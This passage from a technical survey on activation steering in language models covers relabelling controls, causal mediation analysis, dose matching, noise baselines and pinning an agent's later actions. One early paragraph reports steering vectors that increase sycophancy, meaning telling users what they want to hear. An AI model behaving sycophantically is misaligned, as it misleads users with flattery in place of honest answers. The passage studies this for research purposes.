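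On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Gemma, Llama and Mistral followed the index under all five reassignments, while Qwen followed meaning under all five.

This objection doesn't apply to every answer-stage result. The correct answers to GSM8K problems are numbers that differ from problem to problem, so a preference for one label can't explain the gain from steering only the answer. Cox and colleagues randomized the order of the options to guard against the same problem, and the tool-use experiments used renamed headings for the same reason.

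Even a vector that passes a relabelling test may behave differently when the model writes freely. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) on two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector strongly shifted answers to A-or-B questions towards the refusing option but didn't increase refusals in open-ended responses. The sycophancy vector didn't increase sycophantic answers to the A-or-B questions, but it raised the sycophancy of open-ended responses by 1.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

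## What each experimental design can show about cause

A flip rate measures how often steering changes an answer, but not by which route. To separate the routes, an experimenter has to fix some of them and let the others vary. Mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies how a cause produces its effect, defines the effect through each route.

### Total, direct and mediated effects

Suppose an experimenter edits a model's state while it reasons and stops before the answer. Let Y be 1 if the model gives the answer that steering aims for, and 0 otherwise. Write Y(e, t) for the outcome with the edit on (e = 1) or off (e = 0) and with reasoning text t. T₁ is the text the model writes with the edit, and T₀ is the text it writes without it. Averaging over many questions and runs, which E stands for, gives three effects:

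Total effect: TE = E[Y(1, T₁)] − E[Y(0, T₀)]

Direct effect: DE = E[Y(1, T₀)] − E[Y(0, T₀)]

Mediated effect: ME = TE − DE = E[Y(1, T₁)] − E[Y(1, T₀)]

The total effect is the difference between ordinary steered and unsteered runs. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter applies the edit but makes the model continue from the unsteered text. The mediated effect is the rest of the total effect, which is the change from switching to the steered text while the edit stays on. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) defines the effects of an AI agent's steps in the same way.

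"Direct" here means any effect that doesn't pass through the text, so the direct effect isn't the same as the direct route. In this example, the edit has ended by the time the model answers, so the whole direct effect passes through the cache. If the edit were still active at the last token before the answer, the direct effect would also include the direct route. To isolate the direct route, an experiment would have to hold both the text and the earlier cached states fixed.

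A claim that steering "bypasses the reasoning" is therefore incomplete until it specifies what the experimenter held fixed.

### Why an effect may have no unique shares

Imagine an experiment that tests the edited state and the changed text in every combination, with these success rates:

| | Original text | Changed text |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited state | 20% | 50% |
| Edited state | 30% | 80% |

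The total effect is 80 − 20 = 60 points. The changed text alone adds 30 points and the edited state alone adds 10, which leaves 20 points unexplained. These 20 points are the interaction, the extra effect that appears only when both changes are present:

80 − 50 − 30 + 20 = 20

It might arise if the altered cache matters mainly when the text leaves the answer open.

There is no unique way to divide the 60 points between text and state. If we count the text first, it gets 30 points (50%) and the state gets the other 30. If we count the state first, it gets 10 points and the text gets 50 (83%). The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing a joint result, averages the two orders and gives the text 40 points (67%), but choosing a rule adds no information about the model.

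Even the size of the interaction depends on whether we compare differences or ratios. The changed text multiplies the success rate by 2.5, and the edited state multiplies it by 1.5. Applying both to 20% gives 75%, close to the actual 80%, so the interaction nearly disappears when we use ratios.

None of this is a problem when the interaction is small. In the four versions that Zhang and colleagues ran for *REACT*, the interaction is 1.3 points on one benchmark and −0.2 on the other, so the order of counting hardly changes their figure of 98%. An experiment that leaves out one of the four combinations can't rule out a large interaction.

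### What each design leaves open

The designs in this table differ in where the edit acts and in whether the model writes its own text. In a "fixed-text run", the model processes the same words with and without the edit.

| Design | Routes left open to the answer | Claim it can support | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous edit | Direct, cache and text | Steering changes the answer | The reasoning carried the change |
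| Reasoning-only edit | Cache and text | The answer can change without a push on the answer tokens | The words carried the change, not the cache |
| Answer-only edit | Direct, plus cache and text within a longer answer | The answer can change while the reasoning and its cached states stay the same | The model used its reasoning differently |
| Single edit early in the reasoning | Cache and text | One brief edit can start a change that reaches the answer | The edited state itself lasted until the answer |
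| Fixed-text run | Cache, plus direct if the edit covers the answer | Altered states can change the answer without changing the words | The cache matters as much when the model writes freely |
| Text replacement | Text | The answer depends on the replaced words | Steering works by changing those words |

The claims in the third column also require the controls described below.

*Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a single edit, steering only the first generation step along a feature related to reasoning, and then measures accuracy and response length. The edit could work by changing the first word or by leaving an altered state behind, and the two measures alone can't distinguish these possibilities.

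Combining designs rules out more of the ways an edit could affect the output. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* applies an edit at one reasoning step while keeping that step's text fixed, so the effect can't come from a change in the step's words. Text replacement is more informative about steering when the replacement is text that the steered model wrote. Running the model on that text without the edit gives E[Y(0, T₁)]. This combination of no edit with steered text is missing from a comparison of steered, unsteered and fixed-text runs.

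### Whether later steps use the edited value

A fixed-text run can show that an altered state affects later output, but the state might only be making certain words more likely. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) devised a stricter test. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. Each of these states includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves.

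They edited the model's internal state at the token where it had written this bit, so that the state corresponded to the opposite value, but left the printed bit unchanged. If the model computes from the edited value, the next bit should be what the rules give when the next move is applied to that value.

Shih and colleagues ran the test with two sets of rules and scored cases where the original and edited values led to different next bits. The model's next bit followed from the edited value in 80% of these cases under one set of rules and 91% under the other. Comparable edits in random or unrelated directions had this effect in about 2% of cases. When they kept the edit the same and changed the next move, the model's output usually changed to match, which wouldn't happen if the edit only favoured one answer.

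They then tried a function vector, a steering vector built from the average outputs of selected attention heads. It produced the target next state in 64.3% of new cases under the first set of rules, not far below the targeted edit's 80%. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the directions that the targeted edit used. So two edits can have similar success rates while changing the model's state in very different ways, although later layers might convert one change into the other.

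### Matching the dose

Adding a vector at one token is a different intervention from adding it at hundreds of tokens, even if α is the same. If editing 500 reasoning tokens flips more answers than editing one answer letter, the reasoning may be the better place to steer, or the difference may come from the larger number of edits.

The strength limits in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* show that comparing edits at different token positions with the same steering factor can be misleading. Each limit is the smallest factor at which most outputs start to become corrupted. For Gemma, a factor of 10 is a fifth of the limit at the last prompt token but more than three times the limit at all tokens. A comparison at 10 would therefore be between a mild edit and one that corrupts most outputs.

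In that study, the limit was as high for editing all output tokens as for editing the last prompt token, but responses were at most 32 tokens long. The limits may not apply to a reasoning block of several hundred tokens, where Belitsky and colleagues warn that repeated edits could compound.

No single adjustment makes two edit sites equivalent. Editing the same number of tokens at each site gives different strengths from using the same fraction of each site's limit. It's safer to test a range of strengths at each site and compare the whole curves, including how often the output breaks down. If one site works better at every rate of breakdown, the choice of α can't explain the difference.

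The size of an edit also matters relative to the changes a model makes by itself. Shih and colleagues gave Qwen and Llama models ten examples of a simple task, such as translating words into Spanish, and measured how much each model's state changed when they shuffled the answers among the examples. The function vectors that restored the task after shuffling were 77 times as long as the typical change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama.

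Edits of the natural size had little effect. Copying in the whole state from the correct prompt at one layer produced less than 2% of the gain from copying the states at that layer and all later ones. The two settings were chosen because steering worked well in them, but the results show that a vector can restore a behaviour without recreating the state that normally goes with it.

### Direction, noise and answer format

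The usual control for edit size is a random vector of the same length, added at the same tokens and layer, but an edit can outperform this control without being specific to the task. Shih and colleagues found that their Llama model responded selectively to the task's own direction, while Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same size. If they had compared against only a random vector, the Qwen result might have looked more specific than it was. The unrelated true-or-false direction that Esakkiraja and colleagues used is a better control because it comes from a real distinction in the model's states.

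Sampling noise can make answers flip without any steering, so an experimenter should also run the unsteered model twice and count the flips between the two runs. Greedy decoding doesn't always remove the problem. Mahale cites a test by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature zero included 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. They differed after that because the server's load changed how it grouped requests, which slightly changed the arithmetic.

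Noise can also create false patterns between experiments that share a baseline. If the unsteered run happens to score three points too low, every steering effect measured against it looks three points too large. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tests vectors from one setting in another. The effect of a transferred vector correlated strongly with how steerable the new setting was (r = 0.87 across types of cue and 0.97 across datasets), but the shared baseline inflated these figures. A split-half control, which measures transfer and steerability on separate halves of the data, still supported the main conclusion.

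The baseline must also use the same software and numerical precision as the steered runs. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) compares steered models whose weights were compressed to 4 bits with unsteered models at full precision, so a difference between them could come from the compression rather than the steering. The paper acknowledges that it has no matching baseline.

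Controls for answer format help experimenters tell a changed decision from a corrupted output or a change only in the answer label. Experimenters should count unusable outputs separately. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis* used a language model to label each output as normal, related to the target concept, or corrupted, and the labels matched a human's on 94% of 102 examples. When the answer is a letter or number, experimenters should also change what each letter or number means, as Gao and colleagues did, to check whether the vector just favours a particular token.

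### Measuring a mediator or changing it

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked whether low confidence leads a model to decline a question, and tried to measure the routes without holding any of them fixed. Gemma 3 27B responded to factual questions with a single digit and no reasoning. It used 1 to 4 to choose an answer and 5 to decline.

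They computed a confidence vector from the last prompt token, using correct answers that the model had strongly preferred over declining and others that it had only weakly preferred. They then tested steering on 500 new questions. The model declined 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push toward high confidence.

To explain this change, they measured two possible mediators. The confidence shift is how much steering widened the gap between the probability of the best answer and that of declining. The policy shift is how much steering changed the model's chance of declining at a given level of confidence. With X as the steering strength, they fitted these equations:

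M₁ = a₁X + error

M₂ = a₂X + error

log-odds of declining = c′X + b₁M₁ + b₂M₂

Here M₁ is the confidence shift and M₂ is the policy shift. The product a₁b₁ estimates the effect through confidence, a₂b₂ estimates the effect through policy, and c′ estimates the direct effect, which neither accounts for. The estimated total effect was −0.82. The estimated effect through confidence was −0.55 (67.1% of the total), the effect through policy was −0.22 (26.2%), and the direct effect was −0.32.

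These figures add up to −1.09, about a third more than the total effect, because the equation uses log-odds, so they aren't shares of that effect. Kumaran and colleagues point this out but still consider the relative sizes meaningful.

The change from 66.5% to 7.0% is good causal evidence that the vector affects whether the model declines, because the experimenters set the steering strength themselves. The 67.1% figure is weaker evidence because they only observed the confidence shift, which could be a by-product of some other change that also makes the model answer. Kumaran and colleagues state that their interpretation assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding and that the confidence shift comes before the decision.

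That order is doubtful for this measure of confidence. The model chose the digit with the highest probability, with 5 always meaning that it declined, and the confidence scores came from the same probabilities. The model answers if the best answer's probability rises above that of 5, so the confidence shift and the original gap together determine the decision by arithmetic. A vector that only lowered the score of "5" would also raise measured confidence and reduce the number of declined questions.

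To intervene on the mediator, researchers would apply the same steering while holding an internal confidence signal at its unsteered value. If the model still declined fewer questions, the effect wouldn't depend on that signal. Zhang and colleagues intervened this way on a different mediator, the model's next word, by keeping their edit but restoring the usual word. Kumaran and colleagues also varied the policy through the prompt, telling models to decline whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose. This is evidence that instructions affect the decision, but it doesn't test how the steering vector works.

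### Whether an intervention changes the mechanism

Even an experiment that sets the mediator directly may not show how the model works without intervention. *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a model's reasoning can alter how much the model relies on that reasoning.

Researchers had GPT-OSS 20B add three-digit numbers in steps, then changed a number in its working. In one example, the working for 111 + 435 includes "511 + 30 = 541". If they replace 511 with 611, a model that uses the written number should continue with 641. Across five kinds of step, the model gave the answer that followed from the changed number only 39.3% of the time on average. In the second addition step, which they studied most closely, it did so 21.1% of the time.

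This could mean that the model mostly ignores its own working. To test another explanation, Kang and colleagues recorded attention weights from other problems with no changed numbers, then forced the model to use those weights while it processed the changed working. The model followed the changed number 73.3% of the time. With weights from problems that did contain a changed number, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so forcing the model to use recorded weights doesn't by itself make it follow the number.

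The inconsistent number evidently changed the attention pattern in a way that reduced its own influence. The test was meant to measure how much the model relies on a number, but it reduced that reliance.

When Kang and colleagues changed the model's internal state at a single layer, rather than the written number, the altered answer was common only for layers 5 to 19. They suggest that early layers detect inconsistencies in the working, so the model can still correct for a change made before this range, and that after it the answer is already largely determined.

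The 73.3% doesn't measure how much the model normally relies on its working either, because ordinary runs never combine a wrong number with the attention pattern for a correct one. The task is also easy enough that the model may not need its working, and most other steps showed a weaker pattern. But the experiment gives a strong reason not to treat a low rate after text replacement as proof that the original text was unimportant.

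Final answers can hide this even more. Kang and colleagues let the model continue freely after a changed number and examined 60 of the results by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them, carried it through to a wrong answer in only 3.3%, and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in the rest. Measuring only how often the final answer flipped would have missed most of what the change did to the reasoning.

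Steering could mislead in the same way if later layers compensate for an edit. It could also mislead in the opposite direction, by making an unimportant state look important. Kang and colleagues cite work by Makelov and colleagues showing that this can happen when an edit activates a normally dormant pathway. A vector dozens of times longer than any natural change seems especially likely to do this. In either case, we still know whether the edit changed the answer, but we are less certain what that shows about unsteered runs. Smaller edits and replacement text that the model wrote itself reduce the problem but don't remove it.

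### Holding an agent's later actions fixed

For an agent, an early edit can change the outcome by changing what the agent does next. Mahale separates this from the step's own contribution by changing the action at one step and pinning every later action to the one the agent took in the original run:

DE(k) = E[Y | new action at step k, later actions as in the original run] − Y(original run)

Suppose steering makes an agent search the web instead of a company database, and the experimenter then forces it to make the same later tool calls as it did without steering. If the outcome still changes, the search affected it other than through those later calls.

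Pinning fixes only the later actions, so the "direct" effect still includes the edit's influence through other routes. The edit can leave altered states in the cache, and the agent may write different reasoning between the pinned calls unless the experimenter fixes that text too. A pinned call can also return a different result if the earlier step changed a file or a database.

Mahale illustrates the method with a simulated chain of four steps, each of which produces 0 or 1. A retrieval step picks its value at random, and a later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of these two values, and the other two steps do nothing. In a run where both values were 1, drawing a new value for the retrieval lowers the expected outcome by 0.50 if the tool call can respond and by 0.25 if the tool call is held at 1, so half of the effect is direct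 and half passes through the tool call.

The pinned action may be one the agent would rarely take. When the retrieval's value changes, the simulated agent would choose the original tool call only 10% of the time. The direct effect then describes an unlikely sequence of actions, and Mahale recommends treating the mediated effect as a bound, not a precise estimate.

If every later step makes a fresh random choice, redrawing the inactive first step seems to lower the outcome by 0.50, as much as redrawing the retrieval does, because the retrieval gets redrawn too. Reusing the original random numbers gives the inactive step an effect of exactly zero. But an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step is inactive. In the 10% of runs where the tool call reverses the retrieval's value, the change in the tool call cancels the change in the retrieval, so the retrieval's total effect is also zero.

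Reusing random numbers is harder with a language model, because the same draw can select different tokens once the contexts differ. Mahale calculates that if 18% of the probability has moved between tokens, two runs choose the same token only 82% of the time, even with the best pairing of draws.

The direct and mediated parts of an effect can also oppose each other. A retrieved document might support approving an application but cause a later check to raise a flag. In one of Mahale's simulated cases, the direct effect is −0.10 and the mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Dividing the mediated effect by the total gives a "share" of 133%. Mahale excludes such cases from rankings by share, since a step with opposing effects would otherwise rank above one whose whole effect passes through later actions.
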